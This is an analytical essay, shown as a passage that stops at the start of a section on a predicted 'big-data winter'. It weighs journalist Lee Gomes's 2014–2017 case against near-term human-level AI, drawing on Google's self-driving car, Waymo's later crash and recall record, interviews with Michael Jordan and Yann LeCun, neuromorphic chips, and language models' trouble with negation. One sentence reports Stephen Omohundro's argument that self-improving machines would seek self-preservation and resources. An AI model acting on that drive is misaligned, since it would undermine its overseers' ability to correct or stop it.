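# Lee Gomes's case against near-term human-level machine intelligence

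## Lee Gomes's articles on AI and the argument they make

Lee Gomes is a San Francisco technology journalist who, between 2014 and 2017, wrote several articles doubting that recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) meant human-level machines were near. The best known are about Google's self-driving car. The others are two interviews with leading researchers and a report on computer chips that imitate the brain. As a reporter, Gomes asked what an admired system could not yet do, put the question to its builders and to outside researchers, and printed their answers. He never set out his case as one argument, so anyone who wants to test it must first assemble it, separating what Gomes asserted from what his interviewees told him and what a reader must add to connect the pieces.

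Lee Gomes spent nearly two decades writing about technology, according to Cisco's short biography, *Lee Gomes*. For much of that time he was at the Wall Street Journal, as a columnist and a beat reporter covering some of the industry's largest companies. He also wrote for Forbes and the San Jose Mercury News. *Gomes to write new WSJ column called Talking Tech*, from the trade site Talking Biz News, announced his weekly question-and-answer column at the Journal. Its guests were to be executives, researchers, investors and ordinary users, talking about their work in their own words. He kept to that method in his later articles on AI, where much of the evidence is testimony.

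### The articles

Six texts carry the case:

- July 2014: MIT Technology Review's *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google’s Autonomous Cars* (2014), on why city streets are harder for a robotic car than highways.
- August 2014: MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google’s Self-Driving Cars* (2014), on limits that the director of Google's own project volunteered.
- October 2014: an article in Slate under the headline "Google self-driving car: It may never actually happen", which took up the August material for a general audience and drew a stronger conclusion. Governing's *Why the Autonomous Car Might Never Happen* reprinted its opening.
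- October 2014: Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, an interview for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineers' association, with a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.
- 2015: a second IEEE Spectrum interview, with Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook.
- June 2017: IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, on chips whose circuits imitate the spiking signals of brain cells.

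### What the terms mean

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a person can do. In the 2017 IEEE Spectrum article, Gomes called it "generalized intelligence". He explained this as a computer having the reasoning and language skills of a human, and gave HAL 9000, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the model. That definition does not cover seeing or driving, although most of Gomes's concrete evidence comes from his articles about cars. The mismatch matters if machines become good at language and driving at different times.

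The Singularity is a larger prediction that machines smarter than people will improve themselves, and that technological change will then outrun human understanding. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in a 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, which described novelists running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully. Glenn Zorpette's *Waiting for the Rapture*, a hostile introduction to the subject published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, describes the supposed mechanism, in which engineers build one computer with greater-than-human intelligence, that machine designs a smarter one, and the time between generations shrinks from years or decades to weeks or days.

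Believers in the singularity did not all mean the same thing by the word. At a San Francisco conference of enthusiasts, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute that convened it, sorted them into three schools, as Ronald Bailey reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). Vinge's followers held that nobody can foresee what will happen after superhuman minds arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from exponential trends in information technology and expected people to merge with their computers. A third group took from the mathematician I. J. Good the idea that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence feeds back on itself.

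In Good's version of the Singularity, a machine of about human ability starts the process. Anyone who doubts that human-level machines are near must therefore doubt that this form of the Singularity is near. But a person could expect human-level machines within twenty years and still think runaway self-improvement a fantasy. Gomes's articles are almost entirely about human-level machines. The Singularity comes up when he asks Jordan whether he would think more or less of someone who believed in it, and Jordan treats the subject as philosophy and science fiction.

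Deep learning is the technique behind most of the progress that Gomes was weighing. It trains a many-layered network of simple units on data. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the inputs (the brightness of the pixels in a photograph, say), the w's are the weights and f is the curve. Units in one layer feed units in the next. During training, the system compares its final output with the right answer and sends a correcting signal backwards through the layers, changing every weight a little to reduce the error. Engineers call this back propagation. In the interview with Gomes, Jordan pointed out that a single unit is mathematically the same as logistic regression, a statistical method from the 1950s, and that calling it a neuron is "at best,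 a shorthand".

Large language models, the deep learning systems behind today's chatbots, learn to predict text, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. They came into use after the last of these articles, so Gomes was not judging them, but they are now the obvious test of what he wrote.

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse because AI has failed to meet inflated promises. Jordan predicted a similar "big-data winter" in a neighbouring field, in which companies overpromise during a bubble, the bubble bursts, and even sound projects struggle to find money for some years. Neural networks had already been through such cycles, and by his rough count a new wave of enthusiasm for them had arrived about every twenty years since the 1960s.

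### The mood Gomes was writing against

Predictions of near-term AI were specific at the conference Bailey attended in 2007. Kurzweil expected AIs before 2030. Peter Voss, who ran a small AI company, thought they would almost certainly arrive in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. Voss's ten-year deadline passed in 2017, the year of Gomes's article on chips, and nothing like HAL existed.

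By 2014 the optimism had spread from such gatherings to the general press, which cited the self-driving car most often. In the opening that Governing reprinted, Gomes wrote that The Economist thought the technology would probably be ready before the regulators were, and that The New York Times expected cars like Google's to use road space up to eight times as efficiently. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin had predicted in 2012 that the cars were five years away, and in May 2014 he still hoped to be proved right. The press also ran triumphant stories about deep learning, many of them saying that computers could now see as well as people. By 2017, Gomes wrote, the technique had "basically taken over the computer industry".

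Specialists were much less optimistic, at least about cars. John Leonard, who studied autonomous driving at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that he and his colleagues constantly had to fight the assumption that only legal and regulatory questions remained. Fortune's *The hype over driverless cars* (2015) reported that many engineers and automation experts expected a completely autonomous car to take decades, and that some warned it might never come. So Gomes was a dissenter among journalists more than among researchers, and on driverless cars he was passing on a view that a sizeable part of the field already held.

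### The argument in five steps

Put together from the six texts, the reasoning runs as follows. The words in brackets show where each step comes from.

1. A demonstration shows a system succeeding under conditions that its builders have prepared. (Gomes)
2. When a reporter asks, the builders and independent researchers name important things that the system cannot do. (interviewees)
3. Some of those things need something close to general understanding. (Gomes and interviewees)
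4. No known method is sure to supply that understanding. (interviewees, with Gomes concurring)
5. So human-level machines are not near. (reconstruction)

Gomes opened the Slate article by writing that a good demonstration is so impressive that "you might forget to ask about what it can't" do. His example was Google's car, which could drive only a route that the company had already mapped in fine detail. This argument doesn't accuse anyone of faking. A demonstration is good evidence that a system works under the conditions of the demonstration, but the audience is mistaken to assume that it will work as well without them. The gap between demonstration and capability is the difference between what a system does when people have prepared the conditions for it and what it does reliably on an ordinary day, and all six texts deal in some way with the size of that gap.

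The list of missing abilities comes almost entirely from other people. Chris Urmson, who directed Google's self-driving car project, supplied much of it for the car, Jordan did the same for computer vision, and the builders of neuromorphic chips were as frank about their own field. Gomes asked the questions, then selected and arranged the answers. The list has some authority because Urmson had every reason to play down his car's failings. But Gomes's sources did not necessarily share his outlook. Urmson told MIT Technology Review that self-driving cars would arrive sooner than many people thought, in the same article in which he listed what his car could not do.

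The claim about general understanding takes the argument beyond engineering. Some problems on the list, such as a camera blinded by low sun, look solvable with a better sensor or a few more years of work, but others do not. Alberto Broggi of the University of Parma gave the example of a man waving his arms at the roadside. The car would have to understand that he was a policeman stopping traffic. Gomes wrote in Slate that to cope with everyday driving the Google car would need "a level of intelligence that machines won't have for many years, if ever". He did not say there that this meant human-level intelligence, so equating it with the "generalized intelligence" of his 2017 article is a reconstruction, though a natural one.

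It is also the part of the argument most open to challenge, because Urmson had another explanation for at least some of the gaps, which was that his engineers hadn't got to them yet. If city driving requires general understanding, the car's failures are evidence about AI as a whole, but a car that later drove well in cities would be evidence against the sceptic. If it requires only a very large set of narrower skills, both the failures and any later success are evidence only about cars.

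The two candidate methods for reaching human-level intelligence in these years were deep learning and copying the brain. Gomes wrote in 2017 that it "remains to be seen" how far deep learning would carry researchers towards generalized intelligence, and he cited LeCun's comparison of AI research to driving in fog, where the next brick wall might appear at any moment. Jordan thought that neuroscience was decades or even hundreds of years from finding the deep principles needed to copy the brain. Both men were expressing uncertainty, and neither told Gomes that deep learning would fail.

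If nobody has a method that is sure to work, then nobody knows when human-level machines will come, but it does not follow that they will come late. To show that they are not near, Gomes needs a further premise, perhaps that problems requiring a new idea usually take a long time to solve, and the articles never defend one. They better support the more modest conclusion that the successes of 2014 to 2017 were not a good reason to believe human-level machines were near, which puts the burden of proof on the forecaster.

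*Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?*, a critic's reply to the Slate article, made a related complaint at the time. It treated Gomes's pessimism as the second half of a familiar cycle, in which people hear that a product is almost finished, discover that it is still a prototype, and then believe that it is very far off. "Both predictions are probably wrong", the critic concluded, while granting that cars able to drive almost everywhere would not arrive that decade. The critic and Gomes hardly differed on the near term, but they disagreed over whether the length of the list showed anything about the years after that.

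### "Not soon" and "never"

Gomes wrote "many years, if ever", which allows that human-level machines may never arrive but does not assert it, although the headlines in Slate and Governing both used the word "never". Nothing in his argument implies that a machine could not in principle match a person. Zorpette, who was much ruder about the Singularity than Gomes, called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer. He thought machines would probably reproduce its functions in time, and objected only to a timetable of 25 years or so. Gomes's case does not require even that much theory. A proof that human-level machines are possible would not refute it, because it concerns only when to expect them.

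Gomes gave no date on that question. Kurzweil's forecast of "before 2030" can be checked by 2030, but Gomes's "many years" from October 2014 has no deadline. Five years would clearly be too few and fifty would clearly be enough, so anyone who scores the claim has to choose a threshold in between. This vagueness makes the claim safer than Kurzweil's but also less informative.

The articles also take no position on the dangers of AI, which the speakers Bailey heard in 2007 discussed at length. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, for example, argued that self-improving machines would seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources. If Gomes is right about the timing, people worried about AI have more years to prepare, but his doubts have no bearing on how a human-level machine would behave.

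## Google's self-driving car: what the demonstrations left out

By August 2014 Google's prototypes had driven more than 700,000 miles safely, and much of the public concluded that the engineers had nearly finished. Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that this "is simply not the case". Urmson, the project's director, gave Gomes the longest list of missing abilities in any of the articles. Many of these gaps resulted from the way the car used maps.

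### How the 2014 car worked

Most of the work happened before the car set off. A special vehicle carrying a bank of sensors drove each road several times, then computers and people went over the recordings and marked every lane line, crosswalk, stop sign and traffic light. The resulting map placed traffic lights and kerbstones to within inches. Gomes explained that because the map already located stationary objects, the car's sensors and a fairly ordinary PC running Linux could be devoted to tracking moving ones, such as other vehicles and pedestrians. A sympathetic blog post, *Another side to the driverless car discussion* (2014), reprinted this part of his Slate article.

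Google's cars accumulated their 700,000 miles by driving the same roads again and again. Google had mapped only a few thousand miles of road, mostly around its headquarters in Mountain View, California. If "a few thousand" means 3,500, the cars had covered the average mapped mile about 200 times. The map included roughly a tenth of one percent of the some 4 million miles of public road in the United States.

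In the Slashdot discussion *Will the Google Car Turn Out To Be the Apple Newton*, one commenter called Gomes a confused journalist and insisted that the car could manage unmapped roads. Another showed that Gomes was right by citing a WIRED report in which Andrew Chatham, who led Google's mapping, said that without Google's own maps of an area "the car cannot drive there".

### What Urmson conceded

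The car had never driven in snow, and Urmson's team considered heavy rain too dangerous to test in. They had not tackled big open parking lots or multilevel garages. The car could not detect a pothole, or an open manhole unless somebody had put cones around it. It could not tell a rock from a crumpled piece of paper, so it steered around both. When the sun was directly behind a traffic light, it could blind the camera that detected the light's colour.

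In July 2014 Urmson showed a conference a video of a prototype getting through a real construction zone and stopping for a worker with a hand-held stop sign. MIT Technology Review noted that the worker was actually a Google employee. A month later Urmson acknowledged a limitation that the video had not shown, telling the magazine, "I could construct a construction zone that could befuddle the car".

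The software detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. Urmson agreed that it would therefore miss a police officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop. Alberto Broggi had raised a similar case in July as a test of real understanding.

The car could recognise most unmapped stop signs, but Urmson told Gomes that it might run a red light at an unmapped signal because it would not check for one. He thought this very unlikely, since building a signal takes long enough for someone to update the map. But in a passage reprinted as *Driving in Circles* (2014), Gomes reports that the marketing director of a company that makes portable signals told him its crews often tow one to a site and switch it on. A driver could meet a light on the way home that had not been there in the morning. Google's spokesperson replied that the company would have to be ready for that.

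John Leonard of MIT explained why such oddities matter. One driver will hardly ever meet a brand-new traffic light, but on any given day some driver will. If the chance per trip is p and there are n trips, then

chance of at least one encounter = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening on any given trip has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a million trips. Leonard thought the list of such rare events was practically endless. He was 49 and did not expect to see a fully self-driving car in his lifetime.

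Urmson drew a different conclusion from these gaps, some of which he attributed to lack of time. He saw no particular roadblock to mapping the whole country, and he wanted the cars ready by the time his 11-year-old son turned 16, which set his "personal deadline" at about 2019.

### The claim about intelligence

In the Slate article *Google self-driving car*, Gomes (2014) suggested that Google might be building the automotive equivalent of the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s, because everyday driving required a level of intelligence that was "many years" away, if it ever came.

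Later in the article, Gomes described that level as "generalized intelligence", "situational awareness" and "everyday common sense". He would use one of these phrases again in 2017 for a machine like HAL, so the link between driving and human-level intelligence is more his own than the "many years, if ever" sentence alone suggests. But the terms do not mean the same thing. A guide dog, for example, has a good deal of situational awareness but no prospect of general human intelligence. Raj Rajkumar, who directed autonomous driving research at Carnegie Mellon University, supported Gomes on the timing, saying that none of this reasoning would be inside computers soon, which leaves open how much of it a car needs.

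### Templeton's reply

Brad Templeton answered the Slate article in *Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?*, disclosing at the end of the post that he had consulted for Google's self-driving car team. He accepted nearly everything on the list but disputed the assumption that the car had to overcome all of it before anyone could use it.

Templeton wrote that the first driverless vehicles would work only in limited areas, and people would use other transport for the remaining trips. A car that met something it could not handle would come to a safe stop. Someone could then view its pictures remotely and offer "strategic guidance" without steering it. If the sun blinded the camera, the car would not go until it had confirmed a green light. It might brake for a newspaper, which would be annoying but tolerable if it seldom happened. The standard was to drive more safely than people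 do, which is far short of perfection. Templeton found very few problems "unsolvable without human-smart AI", and he thought none of them stood in the way of a highly useful service.

Caution helps only when the car detects a situation it can't interpret. Nothing prompts it to stop if it misses a new traffic light or registers a police officer as just another column of pixels. Templeton's remedy for these cases was to train the vision system to recognise specific things, such as signals, officers and construction flaggers. That depended on engineering progress that Gomes's interviewees doubted would come.

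Templeton also thought that sceptics misread slow progress. Suppose a project needs ten doublings to get from its first prototype to success. Halfway through the schedule, after five doublings, it has improved by a factor of 32. Success requires a factor of 1,024, so the project is about 3 percent of the way there. Someone used to steady growth would expect 50 percent and conclude that the project was failing.

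The arithmetic is right, but it only shows that a project with few achievements could still succeed. A project that had permanently stalled at 3 percent would have the same short list of achievements. To predict success, a forecaster needs evidence that the doublings will continue, and researchers told MIT Technology Review that the remaining problems would get steadily harder. Mileage did grow roughly as Templeton described. By June 2026, Waymo, the company that Google's project became, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about 390 times the 2014 figure. Mileage therefore doubled between eight and nine times in twelve years, or once every sixteen or seventeen months. However, mileage only measures how far the cars went, and the 2014 miles were driven with a person aboard who could take over.

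### Google's forecast stretches

In March 2016, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Urmson publicly changed the schedule. He said people read that it might be three years or thirty, and that "honestly, it's a bit of both" (The Next Web, *Great Techspectations*, 2016). Writing for IEEE Spectrum, Gomes (2016) reported in *Google Self-Driving Car Will Be Ready Soon for Some* that this was a new account from Google, in which the first commercial cars might work only in certain places and weather, starting with sunny, wide-open roads. Urmson had moved closer to Gomes's view on the date and to Templeton's on how the cars would arrive.

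Gomes (2016) used the admission that July in *Silicon Valley-driven hype for self-driving cars*, an opinion article for The New York Times, writing that "in 30 years" often turns out to mean "never". He called highways the easy part and cities the hard, mostly unsolved part, and said that nobody had come close to a driverless car that could do a Manhattan taxi driver's job on a rainy day. When a colleague at an industry symposium around then told him he was a little pessimistic, he answered, "I've covered AI for a long time," according to IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Tech On Parade in San Francisco*.

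The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, objected that "nowhere close" can change quickly. No vehicle finished the Pentagon research agency's desert race for robotic cars in 2004, but five did a year later. This is a fair warning against reading too much into one failure, though a desert course lacks the police officers and school buses that cars encounter on ordinary roads.

### Waymo's record to December 2026

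Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which is a problem for the business but does little to undermine the claim that they can drive. At that volume, an event that occurs once in a million trips happens about every three weeks, so the cars now encounter Leonard's rare events regularly.

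Waymo publishes its crash figures alongside an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Their rate of crashes causing any injury was 0.67 per million miles, 82 percent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo made this comparison itself, and parts of it depend on judgement. It adjusted the human injury rate upward because researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.56 and the reduction to 74 percent, which is still large. The benchmark also excludes freeways. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found 92 percent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians, and the reduction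 has held, at 93 percent, over nearly five times the distance.

Gomes's list has fared unevenly:

- Maps: avoided. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars still travel only on roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, so nobody needed to map all 4 million miles.
- Unmapped signals and low sun: solved or avoided, and the crash figures cannot separate the two. Intersection crashes with injuries numbered 15, where human drivers would have had 404. Cars that often ran red lights could not have managed that, but a car that stops whenever it is unsure might.
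- Potholes, manholes and debris: no longer a serious danger, on indirect evidence. Single-vehicle crashes injured someone in 2 cases against an expected 72. Whether the car can now tell paper from rock is another matter.
- Parking: partly avoided. A taxi drops its passenger at the kerb and leaves, so it has less need of a supermarket lot or a garage than a private car does.
- Rain: largely solved, on the company's word. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions that the cars could handle.
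- Snow: still open. In that same post Waymo described snow as work in progress. Driverless testing began in downtown Detroit in October 2026, as Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, reported, and WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) described the coming winter there as potentially one of the industry's toughest tests.
- Construction zones: still a weakness. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.
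- The police officer: improved, but not solved. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on November 30 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

Such a recall doesn't necessarily take the cars off the road. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) noted that Waymo kept operating normally on surface streets in June. The phrase "failed to stay stopped" suggests that a car halted and then moved off too soon. That is a smaller fault than the one Urmson admitted to, which was that the software could not detect an officer at all.

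At the July 2014 conference, Urmson used school buses to explain what he meant by teaching the car the "semantic meaning of the world." The car should know that a school bus may behave differently from other vehicles of its size. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. Federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents happened after the repair, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

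Gomes called freeways "low-hanging fruit", and Urmson had described them to the Rockefeller Foundation as a "simpler problem" than city streets. Yet in Dallas Waymo opened to the public on city streets first, and in August 2026 Waymo's *From the road* (2026) still described driverless freeway testing there as about to begin. The likely reason is that freeways are easy while a person sits ready to take over. With nobody at the wheel, a mistake at 65 miles an hour is more dangerous, and the car can no longer safely stop in its lane when the software can't handle a situation.

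### Was he right about the timing?

| Forecast | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, 2012: ready in five years | Missed |
| Urmson, August 2014: ready by about 2019 | Missed by about a year in the Phoenix suburbs, by more elsewhere |
| Templeton, 2014: limited service probably that decade, nearly everywhere later | Limited service came in 2020; the rest is open |
| Gomes, October 2014: "many years, if ever" | Six years to a first public service, twelve to 14 cities; no car that goes anywhere |
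| Urmson, March 2016: three to thirty years, depending on place | Between four and five years for the first place; the rest is open |

Urmson revised his forecast again in 2019, after leaving to found his own company. He then expected robotic cars in a handful of cities within five to ten years and everywhere within 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. The prediction about a handful of cities has come true.

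Gomes judged the car's prospects more accurately than Brin or the newspapers he criticised. His doubts about a car that can go anywhere still hold after twelve years. Even his opening jibe in August 2014, about a car that "couldn't drive itself in 99 percent of the country", is still literally true. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's service areas, twelve of which total roughly 1,500 square miles. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported a further expansion in October. Together, these areas cover well under a tenth of one percent of the country's land.

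Gomes gave little weight to the possibility that a car confined to a few cities could succeed, but Templeton saw it clearly. Most Americans do not need a taxi in the middle of Nevada, and a service that gives 51,000 rides a day in one state is not a failure like Apple's Newton. New York is not among the service's 14 cities, so Gomes's example of a taxi in rainy Manhattan has not been tested directly, but 82 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area are a reasonable substitute.

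### Does driving need near-human intelligence?

The evidence is mostly against Gomes on whether driving requires human-level intelligence. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, even though their software cannot do anything like the full range of a person's intellectual work.

A defender of Gomes could reply that people still supply the missing intelligence. They prepare the maps and choose the service areas, and Waymo's remote staff advise a car when it asks for help, much as Templeton proposed. The crash figures do not show how often the cars ask. This reliance on people is a good reason not to call the software a complete substitute for a driver. It does not show that everyday driving needs human-level AI, because the cars' advantage appears in their collision record, and no remote adviser can step in during the second or so before a collision.

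A narrower part of Gomes's case still holds. The longest-lasting faults include mishandling an officer's raised hand, a stopped school bus or a closed ramp, where the car has to recognize what somebody wants it to do. Broggi predicted that kind of difficulty in 2014, and Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, noted that in some cases a software fix had not solved the problem. Gomes and his interviewees were right about where machines would struggle. But they assumed that a car had to understand such situations as well as a person before it could drive as well as one, and in city traffic cars have since driven that well without that understanding. The car's failures in 2014 and Waymo's success since are therefore mostly evidence about cars rather than about human-level machine intelligence.

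## Researchers' own caveats as evidence

Urmson's list of his own car's faults was persuasive because it ran against his interest. Steve Furber of the University of Manchester, who led a major project in brain-like computing, also spoke against his interest when he admitted that nobody had found a compelling mass use for the technology.

Michael Jordan, a leading authority on machine learning, was criticizing other people's work when he expressed doubts about deep learning. It was not his main tool, and in an online question-and-answer session excerpted in Gradient Flow's *Bits from the Data Store*, he said that he turned to neural networks "surprisingly rarely" when he consulted for industry. He therefore had less to lose by voicing his doubts than Urmson and Furber had by making their admissions.

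### Jordan's answers and Gomes's framing

Gomes had a rough idea of what Jordan would say, since he said in his first question that he inferred from Jordan's writing that Jordan saw a lot of misinformation about deep learning, big data and computer vision. In several later questions, Gomes took a stronger position than Jordan would. Gomes called it "an incredible abuse of language" for engineers to speak of neurons on their chips, and Jordan answered that he wanted "to be a little careful here". Gomes asked whether Jordan would ban the brain as a model for computing. Jordan said no, because people should take inspiration wherever they can get it, and in the 1980s the example of the brain had helped computer scientists think beyond machines that do one thing at a time. When Gomes suggested that face recognition still needed clean images, Jordan called that an engineering problem and said it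 would get better.

Jordan said he would spend an unrestricted billion-dollar grant on language, probably starting with a small area such as questions about geography. Gomes found it disappointing that so much money might buy a system that worked in only one domain. Jordan replied that technologies usually develop that way, and that speech recognition had begun with single words and slowly worked up to whole sentences. If he was right, a narrow system can be an early stage of a broad one, so the fact that a system is narrow is weak evidence that broad ones are far off.

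IEEE Spectrum ran Gomes's interview with Michael Jordan under a headline about the "delusions" of big data. Jordan objected on his laboratory's blog. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), a message to a university mailing list, quoted him as saying that big data was "a transformative topic, one that is changing academia", not a delusion. Gomes defended himself in the comments under a post by Bob, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He wrote that he had taped the conversation and that Jordan had approved all of the text except the headline, which an editor wrote, and the opening paragraph, which Gomes wrote himself. Gomes also quoted Jordan's concession that the core of the article "was actually me in my own words".

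So the answers are sound, but the opening paragraph is less so. It says that computer vision is no further along than physics was "when Isaac Newton sat under his apple tree". Jordan had made a different point, that physicists learned something important from the apple but would have been foolish to think they had learned everything. The paragraph also forecasts disasters comparable to an epidemic of collapsing bridges. Jordan did worry about that, but he said it would happen if analysts ignored error bars and other statistical precautions, and on medical data he told Gomes that nobody could be "completely a skeptic or completely an optimist". Gomes's defence listed six of Jordan's statements. Four concern the brain, one vision and one missing error bars, so they support the headline's "other huge engineering efforts" better than its "delusions of big data".

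Gomes's framing then spread without Jordan's answers. On Slashdot, in *Machine Learning Expert Michael Jordan On the Delusions of Big Data*, the user agent elevator copied most of Gomes's opening paragraph and presented it as what Jordan was "basically saying". For evidence of Jordan's views, it is better to quote his replies and treat the rest of the interview as Gomes's commentary. Even the replies are a selection, since Gomes said the transcript covered barely half of what the two men discussed.

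### Does AI work like the brain?

Jordan told Gomes it was "patently false" that deep learning draws on an understanding of how the brain processes information. The brain pretty clearly does not use back propagation, deep learning's most successful training method. LeCun, who had helped to create deep learning, also disliked the comparison. In extracts from the 2015 interview reprinted in Carr's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he named "It works just like the brain" as his least favourite description of the technique. He said it lent deep learning "a bit of the aura of magic", which led to hype, and he blamed earlier AI winters on people who claimed things they couldn't deliver.

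This testimony is strong because the two men had different stakes in deep learning and both knew exactly what engineers had put into it. But it has little bearing on when human-level machines will arrive. Jordan's remark that neuroscience might need decades or centuries to find its deep principles matters only if AI needs those principles first, and he had just explained that deep learning's best method took nothing from neuroscience.

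The makers of neuromorphic chips did want to copy the brain, or at least one feature of it. An ordinary processor is built from logic gates, each of which takes in two values of 0 or 1 and passes a 0 or 1 to the next gate, in time with a master clock. A neuromorphic chip has spiking neurons instead. Each one counts the electrical pulses, or spikes, that reach it. If enough arrive within a set period, it sends out one or more spikes of its own. Otherwise it sends nothing, which saves energy. Programmers weight the connections differently so that one pattern of output spikes means a cat and another means a chair. IBM's TrueNorth chip held a million of these neurons and was the size of a postage stamp. Furber's project, SpiNNaker, simulated them in software on conventional processors.

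At a March 2017 workshop that IEEE Spectrum covered, Furber said there was "currently no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application" in which such systems beat the alternative. Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo did not want the field to waste its popularity on "toy problems". Typical demonstrations included a simple robot that followed a mountain trail.

The main argument for conventional chips was that deep learning does not need exotic ones. Most of its work is matrix multiplication, the multiplying and adding of large grids of numbers. According to the analyst Karl Freund, simple 8-bit or 16-bit circuits can do this easily, and a graphics processor has thousands of cores to do it in parallel. Conventional chips also had the programming tools and trained engineers. William Dally, chief scientist at the graphics-chip company Nvidia, argued that the energy advantage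 of neuromorphic chips disappeared once one allowed for their lower accuracy. Dally was talking about a competitor, so his claim is weaker evidence than Furber's.

Optimists at the workshop thought neuromorphic products for server farms might be only two years away. Furber expected low-power parts suitable for mobile phones within five years, with 80 percent confidence. Phones soon began to run deep learning themselves, and that September Apple announced an iPhone with a dedicated neural-network circuit, but that circuit was conventional silicon, as were the Nvidia and Google chips that filled the server farms. By 2022, when Furber's five years ended, no major phone maker was using a spiking processor. A company called BrainChip had begun to sell a low-power one, so he was right if he meant only that a suitable part would exist. Even a clear miss would not prove him a bad forecaster, because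 one in five predictions made with 80 percent confidence should fail.

### Cluttered scenes and the word "not"

According to Jordan, machines in 2014 could find a cup or a dog in a picture, but they could not cope with many kinds of object in the same scene, work out how the objects related to each other, or answer a question such as "What if I sit down on that?" This was true at the time. Current models that accept images routinely describe crowded photographs and answer questions of that sort, and Waymo's cars track the traffic and pedestrians on a whole city street. Visual perception is still a weakness, though a smaller one. It accounted for most of the models' errors on Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 test of questions that people find easy.

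Jordan's claim about language is easier to test because it concerns a single word. He said Google's search engine handled "not" badly, giving the example "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" To answer, a system has to rank the cities by size, exclude those near a river and pick the second that remains. A search engine that mainly matches words will tend to return pages about cities and rivers instead.

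Search engines were still poor at this a decade later. van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested ranking systems on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as one about a locked box and one about an unlocked box. Each pair comes with two queries, one suited to each document, and a system scores only if it ranks the right document first both times. Random guessing therefore succeeds in

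½ × ½ = ¼

of cases. Most of the older systems did no better than that. Large language models that sort a whole list of documents did best, though still worse than people.

Chatbots have a related problem with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negative and asked again. A model that has said "Madrid" should name another city when the question becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?" Each of the eight models tested repeated its first answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so about half the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 40 percent of the time, though neither is its maker's strongest model.

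Repetition was more common when the model had been surer of its original answer. Yoon and colleagues found out why by examining the internals of several open models. People seem to recall the original answer and use it to decide what to exclude. The models instead turn down the signal for "Madrid" and turn up a favourite alternative, such as "Paris". If the signal for "Madrid" is strong enough, they repeat it anyway. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise found that models respond to negation internally even when this doesn't change their output.

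Jordan's diagnosis has therefore held up for twelve years, with two qualifications. First, hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", and the question has thousands of correct answers, whereas Jordan's "not" narrows a list down to one. A model could fail that kind of question and still handle Jordan's. Second, and more important for Gomes, this fault persisted while language models improved enormously at nearly everything else, so it was a poor guide to how fast their other abilities would change.

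### The winter that Jordan predicted

Jordan expected his big-data winter within two to five years, which put it somewhere between 2016 and 2019.

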